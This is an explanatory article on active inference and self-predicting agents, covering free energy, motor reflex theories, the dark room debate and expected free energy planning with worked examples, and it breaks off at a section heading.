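# Agents that act by predicting: active inference, self-predicting agents and the design of AI world models

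## What does it mean for an agent to act by predicting?

In both artificial intelligence and neuroscience, an agent is a system that takes in observations and chooses actions. Proponents of one family of theories hold that a single probability model can both predict what would happen and decide what to do. On this view, an agent chooses an action by predicting it, or by predicting a result and then bringing that result about. Most accounts of agents instead assign prediction and choice to separate parts of the system. The best-known theory in the family is active inference, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues developed as a theory of the brain. Others come from reinforcement learning, the mathematics of idealised agents and philosophy, and some researchers now build AI systems on these ideas.

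### The usual division of labour

An agent and its environment affect each other in a loop. The agent acts, the environment's state changes, and the agent receives an observation that depends on the new state. The agent rarely sees the state itself. For example, a robot's camera shows the front of a cupboard but not what is inside, and a doctor reads a temperature and has to infer the infection. A competent agent therefore keeps a belief about the hidden state, meaning a probability for each possible state, and revises it as observations arrive.

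*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) starts from this loop to explain what a world model is for. A world model is the part of an AI system that predicts what will happen, usually given possible actions. The paper adapts a scheme from the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li with three roles. A simulator predicts how the state changes under an action, a renderer predicts what the agent would then see, and a planner compares the predicted futures against an objective and picks an action. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also separates the world model, which predicts the next state, from the agent, which selects actions to suit its task.

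PETS, a reinforcement learning method that Nuijten and de Vries (2026), in *Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models*, use for comparison with their own, is a clean example. It learns a set of neural networks that predict what each action will do. At every step it samples many action sequences, adds up the reward the networks predict for each, carries out the first action of the best sequence, and then starts again. (A fixed sequence of actions is a plan. A policy is a rule that picks actions in the light of observations, though writers on active inference often say "policy" when they mean a plan.)

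The robot's builders write the reward function separately from the networks. The networks don't rank possible futures, so the builders can use the same networks for a new task by changing the reward function. If the robot does the wrong thing, they can also check whether it predicted badly or whether they gave it the wrong goal.

### Two ways for prediction to take over

One alternative is to put the agent's actions inside the model. An ordinary world model takes an action as an input and predicts the observation that follows. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that predict their actions and observations together, as one sequence. A model of this sequence is a joint model, and the part that predicts the agent's own future actions is self-prediction. Such an agent has hypotheses about whole "universes" that contain it, rather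 than about an environment outside it. This makes its own behaviour evidence about other parts of the universe. If it cooperates, for example, it has some reason to expect that a copy of itself will cooperate too. These agents still receive rewards and plan, so they don't act by prediction alone. A purer version would have no planner and would draw its next action from the model's prediction.

Some robotics systems are close to this. The Shanghai team describes "world action models", which both predict future states and generate actions. Some predict the future first and derive the actions from it, while others model the two jointly. NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 has a mode that predicts a robot's actions together with what the robot should see as a result.

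The other alternative leaves the treatment of the agent's actions unchanged and has the model give high probability to the outcomes that the designer wants, or that evolution has favoured. The agent then acts until its observations fit. *The free energy principle for action and perception* (Buckley, Kim and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an organism whose model prescribes a certain temperature. When the organism is too cold, it can't meet that expectation by revising its beliefs, so it has to move or shiver. *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization* (Hafner, Ortega and colleagues, 2020) generalises the idea by using one target distribution both as the model for perception, which fits beliefs to the world, and as the preference for action, which changes the world to fit those beliefs.

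A goal in this form is a preference prior, a probability distribution that gives wanted outcomes high probability. To convert rewards into a preference prior, we take the exponential of each reward and scale the results so that they sum to one. If a closed door earns a reward of 2 and an open door earns 0, the preference prior gives the closed door a probability of about 0.88 and the open door 0.12.

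Up to a point, such a prior is a reward in another form. *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (Nuijten, Lukashchuk et al., 2026) shows that an agent that chooses a policy only to make its predicted outcomes score well under the prior behaves exactly like an agent that maximises expected reward. Any difference in behaviour must come from another part of the objective. In active inference, it comes from expected free energy, which scores a plan partly by what the agent would learn from it.

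Moving an agent's actions into the model requires different things of its predictions than moving the goal into it. A joint model that gives the agent a 70% chance of turning left is good if the agent turns left about 70% of the time. A preference prior, which encodes the goal, is supposed to be wrong when the agent does nothing. For example, an expectation of 20 degrees in an unheated house in January is false until somebody lights the stove.

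### The vocabulary, worked on a wet pavement

Nearly all the mathematics in this field uses a few terms that can be defined with one small example. A woman looks out of her window in the morning, sees that the pavement is wet, and wonders whether it rained in the night.

The hidden state is whether it rained, and the observation is the wet pavement. Her generative model is a probability model of how hidden states produce observations, and it consists of a prior and a likelihood. The prior is her belief before she looks, which gives rain a probability of 0.2. The likelihood is the probability of each observation given each hidden state. A wet pavement has a probability of 0.9 if it rained and 0.1 if it did not, since street cleaners also make pavements wet.

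The probability of rain and a wet pavement is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, and the probability of no rain and a wet pavement is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. The model therefore gives a wet pavement a total probability of 0.26. Bayes' rule gives her posterior probability of rain, which is her belief after looking, as 0.18 / 0.26, or about 0.69.

Surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to what she observed. Here it is −ln 0.26 = 1.35 nats, where a nat is the unit used with natural logarithms. An event that the model gave a probability of 1 has a surprise of zero. Buckley and colleagues prefer the word "surprisal" because readers often confuse the quantity with the feeling. A typical sequence of twenty fair coin tosses, for example, has a surprise of nearly 14 nats but wouldn't astonish anyone who saw it.

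KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution, q, is from another, p. It is the average of ln(q/p) over all possible states, weighted by q's probabilities. It is never negative, and is zero only when the distributions are the same. It also depends on the order of the distributions, so the divergence from her prior to her posterior is 0.52 nats, while from her posterior to her prior it is 0.57.

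Variational free energy brings these together. Let q(s) be any belief about the hidden state s, good or bad, and let p(s, o) be the probability that the generative model gives to that state together with the actual observation o. Then

F = Σ q(s) ln [ q(s) / p(s, o) ] = KL(q, posterior) + surprise.

Because the KL term cannot be negative, free energy is never below surprise, and the two are equal exactly when q is the true posterior. If the woman sees the wet pavement and stubbornly keeps to her prior, her free energy is 0.2 ln(0.2/0.18) + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.08) = 1.86 nats. It falls as her belief improves, and it rises again if she overshoots:

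| Her belief that it rained | Free energy (nats) |
|---|---|
| 0.20 (the prior) | 1.86 |
| 0.50 | 1.43 |
| 0.69 (the posterior) | 1.35 |
| 0.90 | 1.47 |

With only two hidden states, free energy is unnecessary because Bayes' rule gives the posterior in one line. But exact inference requires a sum over every possible hidden state, and thirty yes-or-no facts about the world already make more than a billion combinations. Free energy contains only the generative model and the belief q, whose form the modeller can choose. An agent can therefore start with a poor belief and adjust it step by step to lower the free energy, without computing the posterior it is approaching. Machine learning researchers train many generative models this way, and they call the negative of free energy the evidence lower bound.

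By changing her mind, the woman can lower her free energy to 1.35 nats at best. *Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience and frontal cortical coding of abstract structure* (2026) lists two other ways to lower free energy: learning, which changes the model, and action, which changes the world and so the next observation. If she learns that the street cleaners come more often than she thought, and raises the chance of a wet pavement on a dry night from 0.1 to 0.3, the surprise of a wet pavement drops to 0.87 nats. If she instead mops the pavement dry, her next observation has a surprise of only 0.30 nats under her original model.

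Using the mop is the odd case. Her model assigns a high probability to a dry pavement because rain is rare where she lives, and it contains no information about whether she minds the wet. An agent that acted to make the model's predictions come true would still dry the pavement. Active inference relies on this effect, and gets sensible behaviour from it by building the agent's preferences into the model in advance. The designer must therefore decide which of the agent's expectations are forecasts that it should give up when the evidence goes against them, and which are goals that it should keep.

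### Where the ideas came from

The German physicist Hermann von Helmholtz argued in the 1860s that seeing involves "unconscious inference", in which the visual system involuntarily draws conclusions about the causes of what reaches the eye. In his example, people watching a sunset see the sun go down behind a stationary horizon, even though they know that the sun is not moving round the earth. Many psychologists found the phrase self-contradictory because they took inference to be conscious by definition, and the idea had little influence for a long time.

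Predictive coding began in engineering as a way to compress signals. If the receiver can predict the next value, the sender only has to transmit the error. Neuroscientists applied the method to the retina in the 1980s, and in 1999 Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard published a model of the visual cortex in which higher areas send predictions down and lower areas send back only the prediction errors. The model reproduced some puzzling responses of real visual neurons. Also in the 1990s, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues built neural networks that learned by minimising a free energy, and named them Helmholtz machines.

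Friston's free energy principle extended this from perception to life in general. Buckley and colleagues explain the reasoning with a fish. A living fish is nearly always in water, and one that stays out of water for long soon dies, so the fish that survive are those that avoid states untypical of fish. In the language of the last section, they keep their surprise low. Friston argued that they cannot compute surprise directly, so they minimise free energy instead. *The Price Equation Reveals a Universal Force–Metric–Bias Law of Algorithmic Learning* sums up his aim as using a single quantity to address three problems that earlier researchers had treated separately: how organisms stay in order, how brains perceive and learn, and how they choose what to do.

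*A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (Millidge, Seth and Buckley, 2021) divides the principle's history into two phases. From 2006, the argument was informal and mostly about brains. From about 2013, Friston recast it in the physics of random dynamical systems, using a Markov blanket (a set of variables that screens a system's inside from its outside) to mark the system's boundary. The paper calls the theory influential and controversial, and a substantial appendix covers disputes over its assumptions.

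Engineers developed a similar idea, called planning as inference, from a different starting point. Nuijten and colleagues trace it to work by Hagai Attias in 2003 and Marc Toussaint in 2009. The agent has a probability model of states and actions, assumes that it has reached its goal, and infers which actions would explain that. The same methods that infer rain from a wet pavement can then produce plans. The standard versions have no explicit drive to seek information, which active inference claims to add.

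Another source is the theory of idealised agents. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares two imaginary players. Alexei plays a video game that he affects only through the controller. He can hold every possible game in his head and never has to think about himself. Emmy acts in the real world, which is larger than she is and made of the same stuff, and her own next choice is one of the facts about it. Most formal theories of rational action describe agents like Alexei, including AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a learning agent. An agent that predicts its own actions is in Emmy's position and has the same problem. If it already knows what it will do, it is unclear what it means for it to weigh the alternatives. Meulemans and colleagues put their agents in this position so that they can predict other agents. Those other agents form beliefs about the agent to predict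 its actions, so the agent has to model itself as part of the world to model them accurately.

### Predictive processing, active inference and the free energy principle

Predictive processing, active inference and the free energy principle differ greatly in scope, though people often use the names interchangeably. Predictive processing is the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input from a generative model and corrects the model when the prediction fails. Some authors also use the name to cover action. Active inference adds action, and treats the choice of what to do as inference in the same model. The free energy principle is about every system that persists and stays distinct from its surroundings, whether or not it has a brain. *Predictive Processing*, a wiki entry on the online forum LessWrong, presents each of the three as a generalisation of the one before.

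Evidence for one of these nested ideas does not carry over to the next. In one experiment, infants' visual cortex responded when a picture they had come to expect failed to appear, but not when they had no reason to expect one. This result supports predictive processing, but it is not evidence about whether a bacterium minimises free energy. Friston has said that the free energy principle, like Hamilton's principle in physics, cannot be falsified, and that only hypotheses about how a particular system realises it can be tested. Millidge and colleagues describe predictive coding and active inference as process theories, which become concrete only once someone specifies a generative model and an inference procedure. When such a model fails to match the data, those choices are the first things to doubt.

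Engineers can ignore most of this. Nuijten and de Vries gave an active inference objective to a simulated agent that has to swing a pendulum upright. The agent's success or failure is not evidence about whether neurons compute prediction errors.

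## How can predicting an outcome bring it about?

A prediction can bring about its own outcome only if some mechanism acts to produce that outcome whenever it is missing, which is why forecasting rain doesn't make it rain. According to active inference, spinal reflexes are this mechanism for bodily movement.

### From a prediction to a movement

When a doctor taps the tendon below the kneecap, the thigh muscle stretches. Receptors in the muscle signal the stretch to motor neurons in the spinal cord, which make the muscle contract until it returns to its earlier length. These receptors contribute to proprioception, the sense of where the limbs are and how they are moving.

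Adams, Shipp and Friston (2012), in *Predictions not commands*, proposed that voluntary movement uses the same circuit. Suppose that a woman decides to reach for a cup:

1. Her motor cortex sends down a prediction of the signals that her muscles would produce if her arm were already reaching.
2. Her arm is still at rest, so the signals coming from her muscles are different.
3. Neurons in the spinal cord subtract one set of signals from the other. The difference is the prediction error.
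4. The error drives the motor neurons, the muscles contract, and the arm moves.
5. As the arm moves, the incoming signals approach the predicted ones. When they match, the error is zero and the arm stops.

The doctor's hammer creates an error by changing the sensation, whereas the woman creates one by changing the prediction. Her arm moves because the prediction is false when her brain sends it. The word "prediction" is slightly misleading, because it needn't concern the future. Parr, Ramstead and Friston (2025), in *Priors and proprioceptive predictions*, use it for what the brain's model implies about present sensory input.

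In optimal control, the more common theory, the brain calculates which muscle commands will achieve the goal and sends them. It also keeps a copy of the commands to predict what the movement will feel like. Adams and colleagues' theory has neither the commands nor the copy. The only calculation left is converting a predicted muscle length into a contraction, which is simple enough for a reflex.

Some evidence from monkeys fits this. Half a second of electrical stimulation at one point in the motor cortex moved a monkey's arm to a particular place, wherever the arm had started. A fixed set of muscle commands would have moved it to different places depending on where it started. Critics object that half a second of current is unnatural and swamps the cortex's normal activity. Adams and colleagues also compared the descending connections in the motor system with the descending visual connections,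 which they take to carry predictions. The two were similar in how widely they spread, where they end and which receptors they use, but not in the cortical layers where they begin. This anatomical support is indirect because it concerns the kind of wiring, not the content of the signals.

### Why the prediction has to resist correction

The woman's brain could also remove the error by revising the prediction, as happens in perception. She would then correctly conclude that her arm is at rest, and the arm would not move. Whether her brain revises the prediction or moves the arm depends on precision, the confidence given to a prediction or a signal (formally, the inverse of its variance).

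Say that she predicts her hand at 10 cm along the table and senses it at 0. If p is the precision of the prediction and s the precision of the senses, Bayes' rule for two bell-shaped distributions gives a weighted average:

belief = (p × 10 + s × 0) / (p + s)

With precisions of 1 for the prediction and 4 for the senses, she believes that her hand is at 2 cm. With 4 and 1, she believes that it is at 8 cm. Her reflexes then move the hand to where she believes it is, the sensed position changes, and she combines the two again:

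| Hand position after | Prediction 1, senses 4 | Prediction 4, senses 1 |
|---|---|---|
| one round | 2.0 cm | 8.0 cm |
| two rounds | 3.6 cm | 9.6 cm |
| three rounds | 4.9 cm | 9.9 cm |

Even the weak prediction would move the hand to 10 cm if she held it long enough. But intentions are brief, and in a fuller model, evidence that the hand isn't moving would also lower the predicted position below 10 cm.

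Brown, Adams and colleagues (2013), in *Active inference, sensory attenuation and illusions*, simulated a subject with a short-lived expectation of pressing with a finger. They varied how far the precision of its senses fell during the movement. When it fell a long way, the subject pressed as expected. When it fell less, the subject inferred with confidence that nothing was happening, and hardly pressed. Over a range of settings, the force grew smoothly as the prediction became more precise relative to the senses. (The paper describes one and the same setting as a failure of movement in one place and as half the maximum force in another, so its exact threshold means little.)

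This turning down of the senses, called sensory attenuation, would explain why people can't tickle themselves. It also fits a laboratory illusion in which people who feel a force on a finger and try to reproduce it by pressing on themselves press too hard, as if they felt their own push less. People are also less sensitive to touches that an experimenter applies while they move, or up to 400 milliseconds before. On the optimal control account, the brain discounts the sensations that it predicts from its own commands, but it could not have predicted the experimenter's touches that way. Brown and colleagues' explanation covers touches during the movement, because precision falls for the whole sensory channel.

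Their simulated subject closely reproduced the illusion, assuming that people report the bottom of their 90% confidence range rather than their best estimate. The team then removed the attenuation and raised the precision of the subject's higher-level expectations so that it could still move. The subject now matched forces accurately, as people with schizophrenia tend to do, but it also inferred that an outside force was pushing back against its finger. Brown and colleagues compare this to delusions of outside control, which is suggestive but rests on a simulation.

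According to Parr and colleagues, precision in the spinal cord multiplies the error and so sets how strongly the reflex responds. They attribute the exaggerated reflexes that often follow a stroke to excessive precision, because the stroke damages a pathway from the cortex that normally keeps precision down. A rival school attributes these reflexes to a change in the muscle length at which contraction begins, so we can't tell from the symptom alone which explanation is right.

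### What this adds to a thermostat

A thermostat set to 20 degrees in a room at 17 runs the heating until the room reaches 20. We could call the 20 a prediction and the 3-degree difference a prediction error without changing how the thermostat works.

Perceptual control theory, which William Powers set out in the 1970s, describes all behaviour in roughly this way. An organism has reference values for what it perceives and acts to cancel whatever moves its perceptions away from them. For example, a driver keeps the car in the middle of the lane by correcting for wind and slope without predicting either. Parr and colleagues consider the theory largely compatible with active inference, and derive the theory's basic control loop from their own equations by assuming the body responds very quickly. Warren Mansell and colleagues, who work on perceptual control theory, disagree.

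Active inference also describes how the agent perceives. A thermostat uses its sensor reading as it is, whereas an active inference agent combines the reading with what it already expects, so it can cope with noisy or missing signals. But combining the two can also cause errors. If the agent expects the temperature it wants, 20, and gives that expectation as much weight as a reading of 17, it will believe that the room is at 18.5. A thermostat avoids this error because it keeps its setting separate from its reading.

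### From set points to goals

A preference prior extends the idea of a set point from one value to a distribution, and its precision determines how much a departure matters. Suppose an animal's model gives its body temperature a bell-shaped distribution around 37 degrees. If the standard deviation is 0.5 degrees, a temperature of 35 is 8 nats more surprising than one of 37. If the standard deviation is 2 degrees, the difference is only half a nat, and the animal has much less reason to shiver.

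Andy Clark, a philosopher who defends predictive processing, treats the desire to drink a glass of water as a prediction that one is drinking it now. This prediction implies others about the glass in the hand, the bend of the elbow and the lengths of particular muscles, and reflexes then adjust the muscles to match. In *Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark explain how some predictions become precise enough to act as goals. Predictions about the body's basic needs are precise from birth. Others become precise through repetition, as habits do, and people pick up still others from parents and peers.

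### The dark room

If an agent only tries to keep its surprise low, it seems that it should find a dark, silent room and stay there, because nothing would happen to surprise it. Most people would hate a day of this. *The Dark Room Problem* (Sun and Firestone, 2020) argues that the puzzle is harder to solve than it looks. The agent would get hungry, but hunger in an empty room is easy to predict, so it wouldn't surprise the agent. The paper quotes the philosopher Colin Klein's version of this prediction: "I will get more and more hungry, and then die".

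Friston replies that surprise depends on the agent's model. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* (2013) distinguishes how variable the agent's sensations are from how improbable they are under that model, which may include an inborn aversion to dehydration or low blood sugar. Suppose an animal's model gives an hour of darkness in the daytime a probability of 0.01 and each of eight ordinary daytime scenes a probability of about 0.12. Every hour in the dark room then has a surprise of 4.6 nats, while an hour outside has about 2.1, even though the animal can't tell which scene will come next. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* (2018) points out that a bat might be happy to stay in the dark room.

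The reply works only if the animal keeps expecting light, food and company despite what it experiences in the room. After a week of darkness, an ordinary learner would come to expect darkness, and the surprise would fade. Sun and Firestone doubt that such expectations could resist revision in the right way. "I drink when I'm thirsty" has to be open to revision, because people fast, go on hunger strike and refuse unsafe water. If we add an exception for each case, we describe what people do without explaining it.

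Sun and Firestone see a parallel in the history of psychology. B. F. Skinner claimed that reinforcement explains all behaviour, and when asked why people talk to themselves with nobody there to reward them, he answered that they reinforce themselves. Noam Chomsky objected that an answer like this would fit any behaviour. Sun and Firestone think the same objection applies to the claim that people leave dark rooms because they predict that they will leave.

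Van de Cruys and colleagues answered that agents are optimistic, in that they expect to be fed, watered and well. They added that no prediction permanently outranks the others, and discussed the hunger striker as an example. Sun and Firestone, in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, replied that we can't tell which predictions are optimistic until we know what the agent wants. An optimistic ascetic expects a day of solitary meditation, while another optimist expects a feast with friends. Even *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* (2024), which dismisses the dark room complaint, rejects the appeal to optimism, because an agent that belonged in dark rooms would enter one for the same reason that others leave, and that reason isn't optimism.

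Seth, Millidge and colleagues argue instead, in *Curious Inferences*, that an agent minimising free energy over a long period has a reason to explore, because what it learns now will reduce later surprise. Sun and Firestone object that this doesn't specify how long the period is. It also doesn't explain why people replay a favourite song, or why a dying patient finally takes the trip of a lifetime.

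The dark room problem doesn't refute active inference, because an agent with the right prior will leave the room. But the prior then explains why the agent leaves, and someone has to specify that prior. This is no disadvantage for engineers, who also write reward functions by hand. A theory of why people want what they want, however, needs evidence for the prior that is independent of the behaviour it is meant to explain. Physiologists can provide such evidence for body temperature, but it's hard to see who could provide it for a love of poetry.

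### One distribution or two

If an agent uses a single probability distribution as both its forecast and its goal, it can't expect an outcome and also want to avoid it. Sun and Firestone give the example of someone going on a night out who predicts, from experience, that she will drink too much. If her predictions were also her goals, she would drink more to prove herself right, and her friends, having heard the prediction, would help her. An ordinary person instead takes less cash or asks her friends to keep an eye on her. Similarly, people who expect a stock market crash don't usually try to cause one.

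The usual fix is to keep two distributions. One is a forecast of what will follow from each action, which the agent revises as evidence comes in. The other is the preference prior, which stays the same when the forecast changes. Suppose the woman's preference prior assigns a 5% probability to drinking too much. She forecasts a 90% chance of it if she takes her bank card and 30% if she leaves the card at home. The KL divergence from her forecast to her preference prior is 2.4 nats with the card and 0.3 nats without it, so she leaves it at home, even though she is pessimistic about both options.

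This agent behaves sensibly, but it has something very like a belief and something very like a desire, and a single state, prediction, was supposed to replace both. Calling the preference prior a prediction is then mostly a choice of notation, though a useful one because it puts goals and forecasts in the same units.

### Vance's alternative

The repair doesn't apply to the reflex account of movement, in which one descending signal still serves both functions. The philosopher Vance (2017) argues in *Action Prevents Error* that it is a mistake to give one signal both functions, and that predictive processing doesn't need to.

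One of Vance's objections is that a moving person has to track where the arm really is to correct its path. The same pathway would have to predict both the desired position, to drive the arm, and the actual position, to monitor it. Changing the precisions could switch the pathway between the two, but it would have to switch many times within a single reach, and it isn't clear where the desired path would be stored in the meantime.

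Vance also cites patients who have lost all feedback from the muscles of a limb. If the drive to a muscle is the prediction minus the feedback, it should start high and fall to zero as the limb reaches its target. Without feedback it would stay high, and the movement should go badly wrong. Adams and colleagues had replied that predictions can still activate the motor neurons and that vision can make up for some of the loss. But one patient, reaching with his eyes closed, was as accurate as healthy people when he moved fast, and much less accurate at slow and natural speeds. Another could draw figures of eight in the air but couldn't grasp a pen. He kept driving his old car, even at night, but couldn't learn to drive a new one. Vance argues that if this patient's brain had adjusted its predictions to suit the missing feedback, it should have been able to adjust them for the new car too.

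In Vance's alternative, the brain sends real motor commands along their own pathway, as in optimal control, and uses a copy of them to predict what the movement will feel like. The movement then makes those predictions come true, which prevents a prediction error. On this view, the brain predicts its movements all the time, but the predictions don't cause them. This explains the effect of speed, because everyone relies less on feedback in fast movements. The evidence comes from a handful of patients, and Vance bases the claim that they went through no period of relearning on being unaware of any evidence for one. Even so, the results at different speeds are hard for the reflex account to explain.

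### A test with apples

Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *The neural correlates of novelty and variability in human decision-making*, tested active inference as a theory of decisions rather than reflexes. Over 120 trials, twenty-five people collected imaginary apples that they could exchange for money. The team recorded their brain activity with electrodes on the scalp (EEG). On each trial, participants chose between a safe path that always gave 6 apples and a risky one that gave between 0 and 12. The risky path was randomly set to a good state, which gave 9.6 apples on average, or a bad state, which gave 2.4. On some trials, participants could first give a ranger one apple to find out which state it was in.

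The team fitted three models to each person's choices: active inference and two kinds of reinforcement learning, one of which also used a model of the task. Active inference did best on a score that rewards fit and penalises extra parameters. The active inference model captured people's strong tendency to ask the ranger, but not their occasional late choices of the risky path when they knew it was in its bad state.

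The result is good evidence that people value information, but weaker evidence for active inference. Once a player knows the task, asking raises the average from 6 apples to 6.8, so a pure reward-maximiser would also learn to ask, and only the early trials really distinguish the theories. The active inference model also had adjustable weights for the value of information, which the two reinforcement learning models lacked. A reinforcement learning model with a bonus for exploring might have fitted just as well.

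In the EEG data, expected free energy correlated with activity in the frontal pole when people decided whether to ask, and in the middle frontal gyrus when they chose a path. The journal, eLife, rated the evidence "solid" and published the reviews alongside the paper. One reviewer objected that Zhang and colleagues had tested many brain regions and moments without correcting for the correlations that chance would produce. When they made the correction, some of the regions changed, and they conceded that these results were "somewhat unstable". Another warned that their filter, which removed signals slower than one cycle per second, would also have removed any brain activity that built up gradually as people learned.

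## How does an active inference agent plan and decide what to find out?

In the apple experiment, players gave up an apple to learn which state the risky path was in. To make a choice like this, an agent has to compare possible futures. Variational free energy can't do this directly, because it measures a belief against an actual observation. Active inference instead scores each plan by its expected free energy, a related quantity averaged over the observations the plan might produce. The agent favours plans with low scores.

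### Two readings of one score

Take a plan with a single step. Let q(s) be the agent's forecast of the hidden state after that step, p(o|s) the probability that its generative model gives to observation o in state s, and q(s|o) the belief that it would hold after seeing o. C(o) is the preference prior. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2025), in *Active inference and artificial reasoning*, define the score as

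G = E[ ln q(s) − ln q(s|o) − ln C(o) ],

where E is the average over the states and observations that the agent forecasts. For a longer plan, the agent adds up the scores of the steps.

The average of ln q(s|o) − ln q(s) is the expected information gain: how far, as a KL divergence, the agent expects its belief about the state to move once it has looked. With the sign changed, the score is therefore

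−G = information gain + expected log-preference.

The other reading comes from Bayes' rule, by which q(s|o) = p(o|s) q(s) / q(o). This lets us replace ln q(s) − ln q(s|o) with ln q(o) − ln p(o|s), and the score becomes

G = E[ ln q(o) − ln C(o) ] + E[ −ln p(o|s) ] = risk + ambiguity.

Risk is the KL divergence from the forecast observations to the preferred ones. The woman with the bank card compared these two in the last section. Ambiguity is how uncertain the observation would be even if the agent knew the state.

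The two readings agree when q(s|o) is the exact Bayesian posterior for the agent's own forecast. If the agent approximates that posterior, the two readings differ by the average KL divergence between the exact posterior and the approximate one.

### Three buttons

Suppose a machine is in one of two equally likely hidden states, A or B. The agent will see a green or red light, and its preference prior assigns probability 0.8 to green and 0.2 to red. The agent can press one of three buttons, none of which changes the state. The "coin" button lights green or red with equal probability. The "test" button identifies the state correctly 90% of the time, with green for A and red for B. The "steady" button lights green with probability 0.8 in either state.

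The agent expects green half the time from either the coin or the test, so both have a risk of 0.5 ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.2) = 0.223. The coin has an ambiguity of ln 2 = 0.693, because knowing the state wouldn't help the agent predict how it lands. The test has an ambiguity of only 0.325, because knowing the state would make its reading nearly certain. The steady button has an ambiguity of 0.500 and no risk, because the agent's forecast for it matches the preference prior exactly.

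| Button | Risk | Ambiguity | Score | Information gain | Expected log-preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | 0.223 | 0.693 | 0.916 | 0 | −0.916 |
| Test | 0.223 | 0.325 | 0.548 | 0.368 | −0.916 |
| Steady | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 | −0.500 |

The steady button scores best at 0.50, narrowly ahead of the test at 0.55 and far ahead of the coin at 0.92. The coin and the test offer the same chance of green, so their scores differ only by the value of learning the state.

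A button that always lit green would have a risk of 0.22, so an agent that minimised only risk would prefer the steady button, even though it shows red a fifth of the time. Adding ambiguity corrects this, because the always-green button has none and its total of 0.22 is the lowest of all.

A designer who sets how strong an agent's preferences are also sets how curious it will be. If we soften the preference prior to 0.7 for green and 0.3 for red, the test scores 0.41 and the steady button 0.53, so the agent now presses the test, even though the machine is the same and the agent still prefers green.

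### From scores to actions

The standard algorithm repeats the same steps each time the agent acts:

1. List the possible plans.
2. Use the generative model to forecast the states that each plan would lead to, and the observations that those states would produce.
3. Work out the expected free energy of each plan.
4. Turn the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of minus each score and scaling the results so that they sum to one. The agent can also give extra weight to habitual plans.
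5. Carry out the first action of a plan drawn from these probabilities, or simply the most probable action.
6. Take in the new observation, update the belief about the state by lowering variational free energy, and start again.

For the three buttons, step 4 gives the coin a probability of 0.25, the test 0.36 and the steady button 0.38. Friston and colleagues interpret these probabilities as the agent's prior beliefs about what it will do, so the agent expects to follow plans with low expected free energy.

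The list in step 1 soon gets too long to search in full. Four possible actions at each of ten steps make more than a million plans, so larger systems search only some of them.

Besides the current state, an agent may be uncertain about fixed features of its environment, such as how a gate works. Researchers call information about these parameters "novelty". Friston and colleagues also include information about the structure of the agent's model. In their simulations, an agent looks at three coloured balls one at a time and has to discover the rule that makes a choice correct, so it picks the observations that best distinguish between the rules it is considering.

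### Plans that can't react

A fixed plan commits the agent to later actions before it knows what it will find. *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (Nuijten and de Vries, 2026) gives the example of a short route on which an obstacle blocks either the left or the right passage. If both cases are equally likely, "enter, then go left" and "enter, then go right" each fail half the time, and a long safe route may look better. But an agent that enters and then takes whichever passage is open always gets through. Planning again after each step doesn't fully solve this, because the agent may never enter the short route.

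Friston and others addressed the problem in 2021 with sophisticated inference, which recursively searches a tree of possible observations and chooses an action for each branch. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020) shows that when the agent knows how its actions change the world, infers states exactly and has infinitely sharp preferences, the standard scheme maximises reward only one step ahead, while sophisticated inference does so over any finite number of steps.

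*Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries, 2026) compared sophisticated inference with standard expected free energy planning in a small maze. One of two places gives a reward of 1 and the other a penalty of 1, while a safe exit gives a reward of 0.33. A cue reveals which place is right, but the agent leaves the cue at a random spot, so its next move has to depend on where it lands. Over 200 episodes, sophisticated inference always visited the cue and reached the right place 94% of the time. Standard planning visited the cue in 66% of episodes and succeeded in 61%. It gave the same weight to information, but it undervalued the cue because its plans couldn't include a reaction to it.

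### Does the score follow from the free energy principle?

Advocates of active inference have often argued that an agent must plan by minimising expected free energy. They reason that an agent that obeys the free energy principle minimises free energy, so it can't consistently expect to follow plans that would raise it. It should therefore expect to choose plans that minimise free energy in the future, and since it doesn't know the future, it has to average over possible outcomes.

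Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, pointed out that this argument doesn't lead to expected free energy. Variational free energy compares the generative model with the agent's belief after an observation, whereas expected free energy uses the belief before it. A direct extension into the future should keep the later belief, which gives a different quantity that they call the free energy of the future. This equals expected free energy plus the information gain, which cancels the term that makes the agent curious.

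For the three buttons, this adds 0.37 to the test and nothing to the others. The coin and the test then tie at 0.92, so the agent has no reason to prefer the test, even though it would learn something from it. Millidge and colleagues go further and conclude that the free energy of the future discourages exploration, but that depends on their choice to put the preferences in the likelihood. If we do the same and have the model give green a probability of 0.8 in both states, the test scores 1.28, worse than the coin. The agent gains nothing by learning in either version. Kouw (2026), in *Expected free energy as an information constraint on the Bethe Lagrangian*, confirms the basic point in a different way, by showing that the ambiguity term cancels out when the form of a proper free energy is restored.

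Variational free energy is useful because it is never below surprise, and expected free energy also lacks this property. When inference is exact, expected free energy is never above the surprise the agent expects under its preference prior. For the test, expected free energy is 0.55 and expected surprise is 0.92. An agent can therefore lower its expected free energy by learning more, without changing its expected surprise.

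Millidge and colleagues proposed replacing expected free energy with the KL divergence from the agent's forecast of states and observations to a version of that forecast biased towards its preferences. This divergence has a clear meaning and contains the same information gain as expected free energy. But it also rewards unpredictable observations, and with exact inference the two effects cancel in our example, so the coin and the test both score 0.22, which is their risk.

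### Four formulas and one root

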